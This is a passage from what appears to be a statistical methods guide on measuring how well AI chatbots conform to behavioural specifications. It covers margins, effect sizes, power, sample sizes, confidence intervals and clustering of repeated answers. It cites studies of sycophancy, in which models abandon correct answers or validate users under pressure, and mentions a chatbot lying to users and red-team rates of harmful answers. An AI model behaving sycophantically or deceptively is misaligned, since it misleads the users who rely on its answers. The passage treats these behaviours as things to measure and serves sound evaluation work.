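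The same data can pass or fail depending on the margin. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared eight models' answers with those of people in a housing experiment. The researchers had fixed the margin beforehand at 0.20 on the scale of support, and one model passed. None would have passed at 0.10, and two would have passed at 0.25. This is why the EMA strongly discourages choosing or changing a margin after the fact. A reviewer of *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use tools, suggested a margin of 7 points after the outcomes were known, so the paper disclosed the timing and labelled the result exploratory.

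EMA says the margin for a claim of relative efficacy should be based on what a loss of benefit would mean for patients, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. If a feasible trial can't rule out a relevant difference, the company should admit this instead of picking a margin the trial can achieve. The company also may not widen the margin because it expects the drug to have other advantages.

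An AI developer would be tempted to use both arguments, since its new model may be cheaper and better at programming. Those benefits might justify some loss of conformance, but the developer should measure the benefits and the loss and defend the trade-off openly, because building it into the margin hides it.

Researchers who test software often give more practical reasons. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, rather than on a round number. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) fixed its margin before computing any results and justified it as smaller than any plausibly meaningful difference, about a tenth of the effect that had motivated the study, and similar to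 the random variation between training runs. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, notes that its margin of 2 points is the smallest its paired comparisons can show. That is a good reason not to set a smaller margin, but a loss of 2 points could still be harmful.

In a conformance test, the choice of margin should start from how much harm a violation does and how often the clause applies. If a clause applies to a million conversations a day, a margin of one percentage point allows up to 10,000 extra violations a day. That may be fine for a rule about verbosity, but probably not for one about encouraging self-harm. Margins also make more sense for comparisons with an earlier version than for fixed targets, because a developer who promises 95% compliance with a margin of 2 percentage points has promised only 93%.

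Cen and Alur would have policymakers specify the parameters of the test. Chan lists whether and how to regulate adherence as an open question. Until someone settles who sets the margins, developers will usually choose them, and they have an obvious interest in wide ones. They could at least publish each margin, with reasons, before they run the test.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what models can report about their own computation, does not choose a margin. With more than 11,000 trials, even a trivial effect would have been statistically significant, so the paper reports the tightest margin the data support. Readers can compare this with the margin they consider acceptable.

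### Points, ratios, odds and Cohen's h

A margin needs a scale, and there are several. Let a system's conformance rate rise from $p_2$ to $p_1$. The plainest effect size is the difference in percentage points, $p_1 - p_2$. The ratio of violation rates, $(1-p_2)/(1-p_1)$, shows by what factor violations fell. The odds of conforming are the conforming share divided by the violating share, and the odds ratio compares them:

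$$OR = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}$$

Cohen's $h$, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, first converts each rate into an angle in radians:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

An improvement from 99.0% to 99.9% changes the angle from 2.941 to 3.078, so $h \approx 0.137$. An improvement from 50% to 57% changes it from 1.571 to 1.711, so $h \approx 0.140$.

| Effect size | 99.0% to 99.9% | 50% to 57% |
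|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.9 points | 7 points |
| Ratio of violation rates | 10 | 1.16 |
| Odds ratio | 10.1 | 1.33 |
| Cohen's *h* | 0.137 | 0.140 |
| Violations avoided per million answers | 9,000 | 70,000 |

Cohen suggested calling an $h$ of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Both improvements fall below 0.2, even though the first eliminates nine in ten violations and the second about one in seven.

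The two values of $h$ are similar because $h$ mostly reflects how hard a change is to detect. After the conversion, the sampling variance of a rate is about $1/n$ whatever the rate is, so changes with the same $h$ need about the same number of prompts. This makes $h$ useful for planning a test, but $h$ doesn't measure how much a change matters.

The ratio is better for high conformance rates, but it shouldn't be reported alone. The second improvement in the table prevents far more violations because there were so many to begin with. Reporting both the difference and the ratio describes an improvement fairly, and including the two rates lets readers calculate other measures.

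The choice of scale also matters when setting the margin. If conformance to a clause is 60%, a margin of 2 percentage points allows the violation rate to rise from 40% to 42%, a relative increase of 5%. If conformance is 99.9%, the same margin allows the violation rate to rise from 0.1% to 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. For clauses that systems almost always follow, it is safer to limit the ratio of violation rates or the violation rate itself.

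All these measures compare totals, which can barely change even when many individual answers do. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5% were wrong in the first and right in the second. Similarly, a chatbot's conformance rate could stay steady after an update even if the chatbot stopped lying to one group of users and started lying to another.

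### A large improvement can still leave a system non-conforming

Developers often want to know whether a specification affects the system at all. To find out, they compare the system's behaviour with and without the specification, or under a weaker and a stronger version. The result is an effect size, which doesn't establish whether the system conforms to the specification.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes two studies of a chatbot that helps people reflect. The system prompt told the chatbot to avoid being overly agreeable, mildly in the first study and more firmly in the second. The share of its turns in which it validated the user fell from 84% to 52%, an $h$ of about 0.71, which is nearly "large" on Cohen's scale. The participants also differed between the studies, so the firmer wording may not explain the whole drop. Even in the second study, the chatbot still validated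 the user in about half its turns.

Rhodes and Singer could not distinguish the Claude models' advantage on Anthropic's constitution, their own developer's document, from zero. Yet one of the models violated the constitution's hard constraints on none of 88 prompts, and the other on 3 of 87. These low rates are probably due in part to the document itself, because every model in the audit did better on the constitution than on OpenAI's Model Spec. The same two Claude models violated the Model Spec's hard constraints on 19.5% and 19.1% of prompts.

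A test can measure both quantities if it includes a baseline. Caprazli's Specification Profiling Framework uses two turns to separate the effect of a specification from a system's default behaviour. Four commercial systems satisfied between zero and six of its eight constraints.

### What "power above 0.99" means

Power above 0.99 means that a test has more than a 99% chance of detecting an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. It is not the probability that a paper's conclusion is right. When the null hypothesis is "no difference" between two systems, high power also does not show whether either system follows the specification.

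The claim is useful when the stated effect comes from outside the data, for example from a margin. Some researchers instead run the test, take the effect they happened to observe, and calculate the power to detect exactly that. This is "observed power". Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that it adds nothing to the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, with the result expressed as a number $z$ of standard errors from the null,

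$$\text{observed power} = \Phi(z - 1.645)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The p-value is $1 - \Phi(z)$, so each number determines the other. A p-value of 0.20 always gives an observed power of 21%, 0.05 gives 50%, and 0.01 gives 75%.

High observed power does not make a non-significant result better evidence for "no difference". People often assume it does, reasoning that a test with high power would probably have found a difference if there were one. But a p-value of 0.06 gives an observed power of 46%, while a p-value of 0.50 gives 5%. By that reasoning, the first result would be better support for "no difference", even though it is stronger evidence of a difference.

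Calculating power for some other effect after the test doesn't fix the problem. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, the estimate is 2 and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the result just misses significance. The interval includes an effect of 4 even though the test had 97% power to detect one, so high power and a nonsignificant result don't rule that effect out. Hoenig and Heisey recommend confidence intervals and equivalence tests instead.

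Colegrave and Ruxton (2003) also prefer confidence intervals. In their example, beetles reared on two kinds of bean differ in size by 0.37 mg, and the observed power is 0.40. The power calculation assumes that the true difference is exactly 0.37 mg, but the experiment was meant to estimate that difference.

Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts the argument against using observed power for a single test but defends averaging power estimates over many studies, much as researchers average individual measurements. That defence doesn't apply to a conformance report on one system.

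### Recalculating a sycophancy study

Jittham (2026) reports both kinds of power in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, and specifications commonly prohibit it. Jittham gave six models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and asked whether each was truthful or deceptive. In one condition, a user then contradicted whatever the model had answered and asked it to reconsider. The main outcome was the share of reviews that the models called truthful.

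The paper reports that this share rose by an average of 12.8 points under pressure, with $h = 0.31$ and power above 0.99. The first two numbers don't match the paper's own figures for the six models. The increases were 11, 4, 12, 14, 11 and 15 points, which average 11.2. The pooled share rose from 59.75% to 70.9%, so $h$ is about 0.235. With 1,200 answers in each condition, power is still above 0.99, and a corrected 95% interval for the increase is about 7.4 to 14.9 points.

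For single models, the paper gives power of 0.42 to 0.80. Recalculating from the reported shares gives 0.43 to 0.88:

| Model | Increase in points | Two-sided p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 0.079 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 11 | 0.027 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 0.013 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11 | 0.013 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15 | 0.002 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14 | 0.002 | 0.88 |

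The last column is the p-value in another form, as Hoenig and Heisey's argument implies. These calculations follow the paper in treating the conditions as independent groups, but the same 200 reviews appear in each, so neither column is quite right. A more informative calculation in the same appendix shows that 200 reviews per condition give 80% power to detect an $h$ of at least 0.28. This calculation is correct and doesn't depend on the results. It means the study could easily miss a smaller shift in any single model.

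High power also doesn't guarantee that the data are correct. Under pressure, o3 changed 24.5% of its verdicts. It went from right to wrong in 18.0% of cases and, because there are only two possible verdicts, must have gone from wrong to right in the other 6.5%. Its accuracy should therefore have fallen by 11.5 points, but the reported fall was 7.0. Across the six models, the changed verdicts imply an average fall of 13.4 points, more than twice the reported 6.3. Both sets of figures could be right only if the models' first answers differed considerably between conditions, which would be odd for identical prompts at a temperature of zero.

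A more basic problem is the choice of main outcome, the change in the share of reviews a model calls truthful. The user always argues for the opposite of the model's answer, so a model that gives in may move towards "truthful" or "deceptive", and these shifts can cancel out. At baseline, o3 called 50.5% of the reviews truthful. If it had given in every time, it would have ended at 49.5%, a change of only one percentage point. Jittham also reports a much better measure for a clause against sycophancy, the share of all trials in which a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, which ranged from 13% to 27.5%.

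## How many prompts are needed

A chatbot that conforms 98% of the time will fail to show that it beats a 95% target in more than a third of 200-prompt tests. Using more prompts makes this failure less likely, and testers can calculate how many they need before they start. The calculations below assume that prompts are drawn independently and at random from the prompt distribution, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Real tests rarely satisfy either assumption (repeated answers and related prompts, for instance, carry less information than independent ones), so the results are closer to minimums than to recommendations.

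### Proving that a system beats a target

Testers must choose four numbers: the target $p_0$, a higher true rate $p_1$ at which the system should pass, the significance level and the power. A one-sided 5% significance level gives $z_\alpha = 1.645$, and 80% power gives $z_\beta = 0.842$.

The pass mark has to satisfy two conditions. It must lie $z_\alpha$ standard errors above $p_0$, so that a system exactly at the target rarely reaches it by luck. It must also lie $z_\beta$ standard errors below $p_1$, so that a good system usually does reach it. The smallest adequate test is the one in which both conditions give the same mark:

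$$p_0 + z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}} = p_1 - z_\beta\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

To show a rate above 95% when the truth is 97%, a tester needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.2179 + 0.842 \times 0.1706}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 631$$

The formula uses a normal approximation, but the exact binomial distribution gives almost the same answer. With 631 prompts, a system passes if it has at most 22 violations. A system that complies 95% of the time has a little under a 5% chance of passing, and one that complies 97% of the time has about an 80% chance.

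NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, applies the same formula to a factory. A manager who wants a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the defect rate from 10% to 20% must inspect 102 items. The handbook also gives a correction for the approximation, which adds $1/|p_1-p_0|$ items, for a total of 112. In the chatbot example, the correction would add 50 prompts, but the exact calculation shows that they are unnecessary.

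The number of prompts depends heavily on the target and the true rate:

| Target | True rate | Prompts | Expected violations by a system exactly at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | 2,740 | 137 |
| 95% | 97% | 631 | 32 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 384 | 19 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1,990 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 20,053 | 20 |

Halving the gap between the target and the true rate from two points to one point more than quadruples the number of prompts needed. In the last three rows, the system violates the clause half as often as the target allows. These tests differ in size by a factor of about 50, but in each one a borderline system would commit about 20 violations. This rule of thumb is useful for planning because it works for any target close to 100%.

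A developer who is too optimistic about $p_1$ will plan too small a test, and its system will probably fail. This doesn't endanger users, because the risk of a false pass stays at 5% whatever value of $p_1$ the developer assumed.

### Tests that allow no violations

The smallest test that can support a claim is one that the system passes only if every answer conforms. If the true rate is $p_0$, the chance that $n$ independent answers all conform is $p_0^n$. Requiring this to be at most 5% gives

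$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p_0}$$

If every answer conforms, a test needs 59 prompts to support a conformance rate above 95% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, a rate above 99% needs 299 prompts, above 99.9% needs 2,995, and above 99.99% needs 29,956.

After $n$ answers without a violation, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about $3/n$, because $\ln(1-v)$ is approximately $-v$ for a small violation rate $v$, and $\ln 0.05$ is approximately $-3$. Doctors know this as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the rule for samples of more than 30 patients and urged surgeons to remember it when a report on a new operation lists no complications. A standard from the industrial standards body ASTM (2023) covers the same problem in manufacturing, when inspectors find no defects in a shipment.

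Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. If a model safely answers all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers to such prompts is about 0.57%.

Zero-failure tests are cheap, but they are hard on good systems. A system with a true rate of 99.9% violates the clause only a tenth as often as a 99% target allows, yet it fails the 299-prompt test about 26% of the time, because $0.999^{299} \approx 0.74$. To have an 80% chance of passing, a system needs a true rate of about 99.93%. Allowing a few violations in a larger test helps considerably. Each of these plans limits the risk of a false pass to 5% for a 99% target:

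| Violations allowed | Prompts | Chance of passing at 99.5% | Chance of passing at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | 1,990 | 80% | over 99.9% |

The tester has to pick a row in advance. Suppose someone plans for 299 prompts, sees one violation, and continues to 473 in the hope of passing under the second row. The system then has two chances to pass, so one that complies exactly 99% of the time passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Tests that can stop early or continue need separate rules.

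A clean result on 299 prompts is also weaker evidence than it may sound. A system that complies 99.5% of the time is only about 4.5 times as likely to produce one as a system that complies 99% of the time. Kaur calculates that a clean result needs 458 prompts to favour the higher rate by a factor of ten.

### Which interval to use for a small test

The sample-size formula and the textbook confidence interval both rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations follows a bell curve. Small tests may have too few observations for this to hold. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 tests of each size for each rate, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. In the small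 tests, textbook intervals contained it much less often than they should have.

Bootstrap intervals did badly too. To make one, a tester draws thousands of new samples from the original results, with replacement, and measures how much the rate varies between them. Resampling can't produce a violation if the original results contain none, so after 20 conforming answers out of 20, the bootstrap interval shrinks to a single point, as the textbook interval does.

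This matters for proposals such as that of Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*. They use bootstrap intervals to decide whether an AI product meets a fixed target, such as catching 98% of fraudulent card payments. Their index is

$$\frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{target}}{\text{observed rate} - \text{lower end of the interval}}$$

An index of 1 is the minimum, and anything above 2 counts as excellent. The index is undefined for a product that made no mistakes in the test, because the denominator would be zero. A larger test can also raise the index without the system being any better. A system with an observed rate of 97% and a target of 95% would have an index of about 1.5 on 631 prompts and 3.0 on four times as many.

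Three common alternatives are the Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian intervals. If $s$ out of $n$ answers conform, the Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities to include every rate at which the chance of $s$ or more conforming answers and the chance of $s$ or fewer are both at least 2.5%. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

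| Conforming answers | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 43.9% to 100% | 29.2% to 100% | 39.8% to 99.4% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| 196 of 200 | 96.1% to 99.9% | 95.0% to 99.2% | 95.0% to 99.5% | 95.0% to 99.2% |

With 200 prompts the three alternatives hardly differ. With three prompts they differ a lot, although all of them show that the test was far too small. (The Bayesian interval excludes 100% even after a perfect score, because it cuts 2.5% off each end of the distribution.)

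Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and find Clopper–Pearson too wide. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) had reached much the same view in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calling Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative". They also showed that the textbook interval can be unreliable even with a few hundred observations. If a system's true violation rate is 0.5%, the textbook 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 prompts, but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

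One extra prompt makes such a difference because violations come in whole numbers. In about 15% of tests of this size, the system commits exactly one violation. The interval for the violation rate then extends to 0.5006% with 591 prompts, which includes the true rate of 0.5%, but only to 0.4997% with 592, which excludes it. OpenAI's suite has 596 prompts, so this example is close to real practice, although no model tested on the suite has yet come near a 99.5% conformance rate.

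For pass/fail decisions, however, the width of Clopper–Pearson intervals matters less than their guarantee that the risk of error never exceeds the stated level. Brown and colleagues accept the method where someone insists on that guarantee, as a tester who certifies a system should. Under a one-sided 95% Wilson limit, 268 conforming answers out of 268 would be enough to claim a rate above 99%, but a system at exactly 99% produces that result 6.8% of the time, which is more than the stated 5%. A tester can reasonably use a Wilson interval to describe a result and exact binomial probabilities to decide the verdict. The guarantee requires some extra prompts, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for how many.

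Bayesian intervals depend on the prior, especially when a test finds no violations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting results. After 299 conforming answers out of 299, a uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the violation rate is below about 1.0%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" choice that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, lowers that bound to 0.64%. The paper recommends a prior that reflects what people actually know. This makes sense for a team making its own decisions, but it is less attractive when a developer has to convince a regulator, because the developer's confidence in its own product would then count as evidence.

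### Comparing two systems on the same prompts

Comparing two measured rates takes more prompts than comparing one rate with a fixed target, because both rates have sampling error. If each system answers its own random sample, the number of prompts per system is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

A two-sided test uses $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ instead of $z_\alpha$. In a one-sided test, it takes 3,679 prompts per version to show that an update has halved the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%, compared with 1,990 prompts to show that a system with 99.5% compliance exceeds a fixed target of 99%.

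Testers can often save prompts by giving both systems the same ones. Some prompts are hard for every system, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the tester compares the two answers prompt by prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a paired comparison as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A - s_B)}{n}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two systems' scores on the same prompt. The number of prompts needed to detect a difference $\delta$ is

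$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the difference between the systems' expected scores varies from prompt to prompt. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the randomness in each system's answers to a single prompt, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per prompt.

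In Miller's example, the answers have no randomness, $\omega^2$ is 1/9, and the tester wants 80% power to detect a difference of 3 points:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.842)^2 \times \frac{1}{9}}{0.03^2} \approx 969$$

Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. The formula is right, but the value of 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the two models' scores appears to be a slip. The example assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12, and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference is then $\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{12}-2\times 0.5\times\frac{1}{12} = \frac{1}{12}$, which gives 727 questions rather than 969. A correlation of one third would give 969.

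Conformance tests usually produce verdicts instead of scores between 0 and 1. For verdicts with one answer per prompt, the calculation needs only the disagreement rate $d$, the share of prompts on which one system conforms and the other doesn't:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a 3-point difference between two systems takes 429 prompts if they disagree on 5% of the prompts, and 1,737 if they disagree on 20%. Prompts on which both systems conform or both violate the specification don't help to show which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, therefore treats a 3.0-point gain between two versions that rarely disagreed as more informative than a 3.5-point gain between versions that disagreed more often.

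An exact paired test at the two-sided 5% level also needs at least six disagreements between two systems to find a significant difference. If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, so five disagreements all favour the same system 6.25% of the time, and six do so 3.1% of the time. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of AI agents with 60 tasks per benchmark, points out that six tasks are 10% of the total, so no measured improvement below 10 percentage points could have been significant. A method that truly fixed 5% of the tasks and spoiled none would have had a 7.9% chance of detection, and the study would have needed 157 tasks per benchmark to raise this to 80%.

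Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the required number of prompts by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala describes the unpaired formula as Miller's, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.) Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 displayed rankings had too few prompts for 80% power to detect a gap of the size shown. In one case, two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 prompts, with a p-value of 0.049 from the approximate test and 0.054 from the exact test. Detecting a gap this small reliably would take about twice as many prompts.

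### What OpenAI's 596 prompts can resolve

The prompts in OpenAI's Model Spec suite were not randomly sampled, so sampling error makes sense only if we treat them as a sample from a larger population of similar prompts that the team could have written. Kotawala makes the same assumption about leaderboards, and notes that without it the gap between models' scores on those exact prompts is a fixed number.

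On that assumption, the 95% interval for a model that scores 87% is

$$87\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.87\times 0.13}{596}} \approx 87\% \pm 2.7 \text{ points}$$

The Wilson interval is similar, from 84.1% to 89.5%. The intervals for differences between models are wider. These treat the models' results as independent:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking (89%) and GPT-4o (72%) | 17 | 12.6 to 21.4 |
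| GPT-5 Thinking (89%) and GPT-5.3 Instant (84%) | 5 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (87%) and GPT-5.3 Instant (84%) | 3 | −1.0 to 7.0 |
| GPT-5 Thinking (89%) and GPT-5.4 Thinking (87%) | 2 | −1.7 to 5.7 |

The improvement since GPT-4o is far too large to be sampling error. But the data can't show whether the drop in the last row, from 89% to 87% with the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking, means that OpenAI's models have become slightly worse at following the Model Spec. Detecting a drop of this size with 80% power takes about 4,140 prompts per model if each model gets its own prompts.

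All the models answered the same 596 prompts, so a paired comparison is possible and would need fewer prompts than an unpaired one. The number needed depends on how often the two models disagreed, which can't be worked out from their overall rates. If they disagreed on 10% of prompts, the test would need 1,955 prompts. The existing 596 would be enough only if they disagreed on about 3% or fewer, which seems optimistic for two models that each fail more than 10%.

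Comparing models section by section, as Guo and Wolfe advise, makes the samples smaller. In a section with 60 prompts, a 10-point lead (90% to 80%) would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so one such lead is weak evidence. GPT-5 Thinking's lead over GPT-4o in nearly every section is much stronger evidence, because such a consistent lead would rarely occur by chance.

The suite provides almost no information about any single clause, because it has only 2.6 prompts per clause on average. If a model conforms on three out of three prompts, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its conformity rate is $0.05^{1/3} \approx 37\%$. A model that violates the clause half the time would also conform on all three prompts in one test out of eight. Supporting a rate above 95% on each of the 225 clauses would require at least 59 prompts per clause, or 13,275 in total, with no violations.

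### Testing many clauses at once

A developer may want to claim that its system meets the target on every clause. As with the slices in the upgrade tests by Zhang and colleagues, this claim needs no correction for the number of tests, but requiring every clause to pass reduces power.

Testing hundreds of clauses can take tens of thousands of prompts. Suppose a system conforms 99.9% of the time on each of the 225 clauses, and the developer uses the 59-prompt plan for each. The system passes every test only if all 13,275 answers conform, and the chance of that is $0.999^{13{,}275}$, or about two in a million. The developer would do better with larger tests that allow some violations. With 336 prompts per clause and at most 10 violations on each, a system with a true rate of 99% on every clause has an 86% chance of passing them all. That takes 75,600 prompts, about 127 times as many as OpenAI's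 suite has.

Testers may instead want to find the clauses on which a system falls short. They assume the system meets its target on each clause and flag the clauses with too many violations. The number of tests does matter here. With 100 prompts per clause, a 95% compliance target and a 5% significance level, a tester would flag any clause with 10 or more violations. A system exactly at the target on all 225 clauses would still get about six false flags.

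The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The level for each clause becomes $0.05/225 \approx 0.0002$, and the threshold rises from 10 violations to 15. This keeps the chance of any false flag below 5%, but it also reduces the chance of flagging a clause with a true rate of only 85% from 94% to 54%. Holm's method recovers some of this power by testing the most extreme result first and then gradually relaxing the level.

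*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compared 37 models, which makes 666 pairs. With 100 observations per comparison, the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power was 0.28 standard deviations for a single comparison and 0.48 after correcting for multiple comparisons. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting a difference of 0.28 after the correction would take almost three times as many observations.

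For safety clauses, a strict correction has the wrong priority, because it reduces false alarms by missing more real failures, and a false alarm only leads to some extra investigation. A cheaper solution is to flag clauses at the ordinary 5% level and then retest only those, with 100 fresh prompts each and the same threshold of 10 violations. If a system is exactly at the target on every clause, about 0.2 clauses are expected to be flagged twice. A clause with a true rate of 85% is flagged both times 89% of the time.

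## Repeated answers and related prompts

Writing a good prompt takes effort but resending it takes almost none, so a tester who wants 10,000 verdicts from a chatbot may write 20 prompts and collect 500 answers to each. The sample-size formulas don't work for such a test because they require independent observations, and 500 answers to the same prompt have a lot in common.

### Differences between prompts and randomness within them

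A hypothetical chatbot satisfies a clause 90% of the time. Nine in every eleven prompts never cause a violation. The other two, perhaps long role-plays in which the user suddenly asks whether they are talking to a person, cause one 55% of the time. A random sample of 20 prompts contains three or four of these hard prompts on average. If it contains only two, the measured conformance rate will be about 94.5%, and if it contains six, about 83.5%. With 500 answers per prompt, the tester knows very precisely how the chatbot handles those 20 prompts, but the result still depends on which prompts were drawn.

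Let $p_x$ be the probability that an answer to prompt $x$ conforms, and $p$ the average over all prompts. The variance of a single verdict has two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_x)}_{\sigma_b^2} + \underbrace{E[p_x(1-p_x)]}_{\sigma_w^2}$$

The first part, $\sigma_b^2$, measures differences between prompts, and the second, $\sigma_w^2$, measures randomness within a prompt. In the example the total is 0.09 and each part is 0.045. If the tester draws $n$ prompts and collects $m$ answers to each, the variance of the observed rate is

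$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)$$

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, but adding answers per prompt shrinks only the second. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes this limit of extra answers in its own test, which had 200 prompts and eight answers per prompt from each model.

How much extra answers help depends on the prompts. In an example from Miller, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

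### The design effect

The intra-cluster correlation $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0, every prompt is equally hard and repeated answers are as good as new prompts. If $\rho$ is 1, each prompt always produces the same verdict and a second answer adds nothing. Replacing $\sigma_b^2$ with $\rho\,p(1-p)$ and $\sigma_w^2$ with $(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)$ gives

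$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The fraction is the textbook variance for $nm$ independent answers. The bracket is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. (If some prompts have more answers than others, the average number is a reasonable substitute for $m$.)

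For 20 prompts with 500 answers each and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is $1 + 499 \times 0.5 = 250.5$. The standard error is therefore $\sqrt{250.5} \approx 15.8$ times the textbook value:

| | If the answers were independent | Allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Effective sample size | 10,000 | 40 |
| Power to detect a 3-point gap from a fixed target | over 99.9% | about 10% |

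The power figures are for a two-sided test at the 5% level. A 3-point gap is ten standard errors in the first column but 0.63 standard errors in the second.

A tester who uses the wrong standard error won't notice the low power, because the test will seem to find differences very often. It treats any difference beyond 0.6 points as significant, but the true sampling error is typically several points, so it will report a significant difference about 90% of the time even if the chatbot is exactly on target.

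### How alike are repeated answers?

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured $\rho$ on 99 programming problems, which 16 models attempted five times each under two prompt templates. The values ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little randomness for repetition to average out. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. The temperature was 0.3 for most models, and a higher temperature would probably have made the repeated answers vary more.

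The best evidence on behaviour closer to what a specification covers comes from a study of sycophancy. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent prompts to four chatbots through both the developer interface and the consumer app, repeating each prompt three times in the app. The three verdicts were unanimous 87.5% of the time on whether the chatbot validated the user, 66.5% on whether it softened criticism, 73.5% on whether it accepted the user's framing, and 91.4% on whether it sided with both parties to the same conflict.

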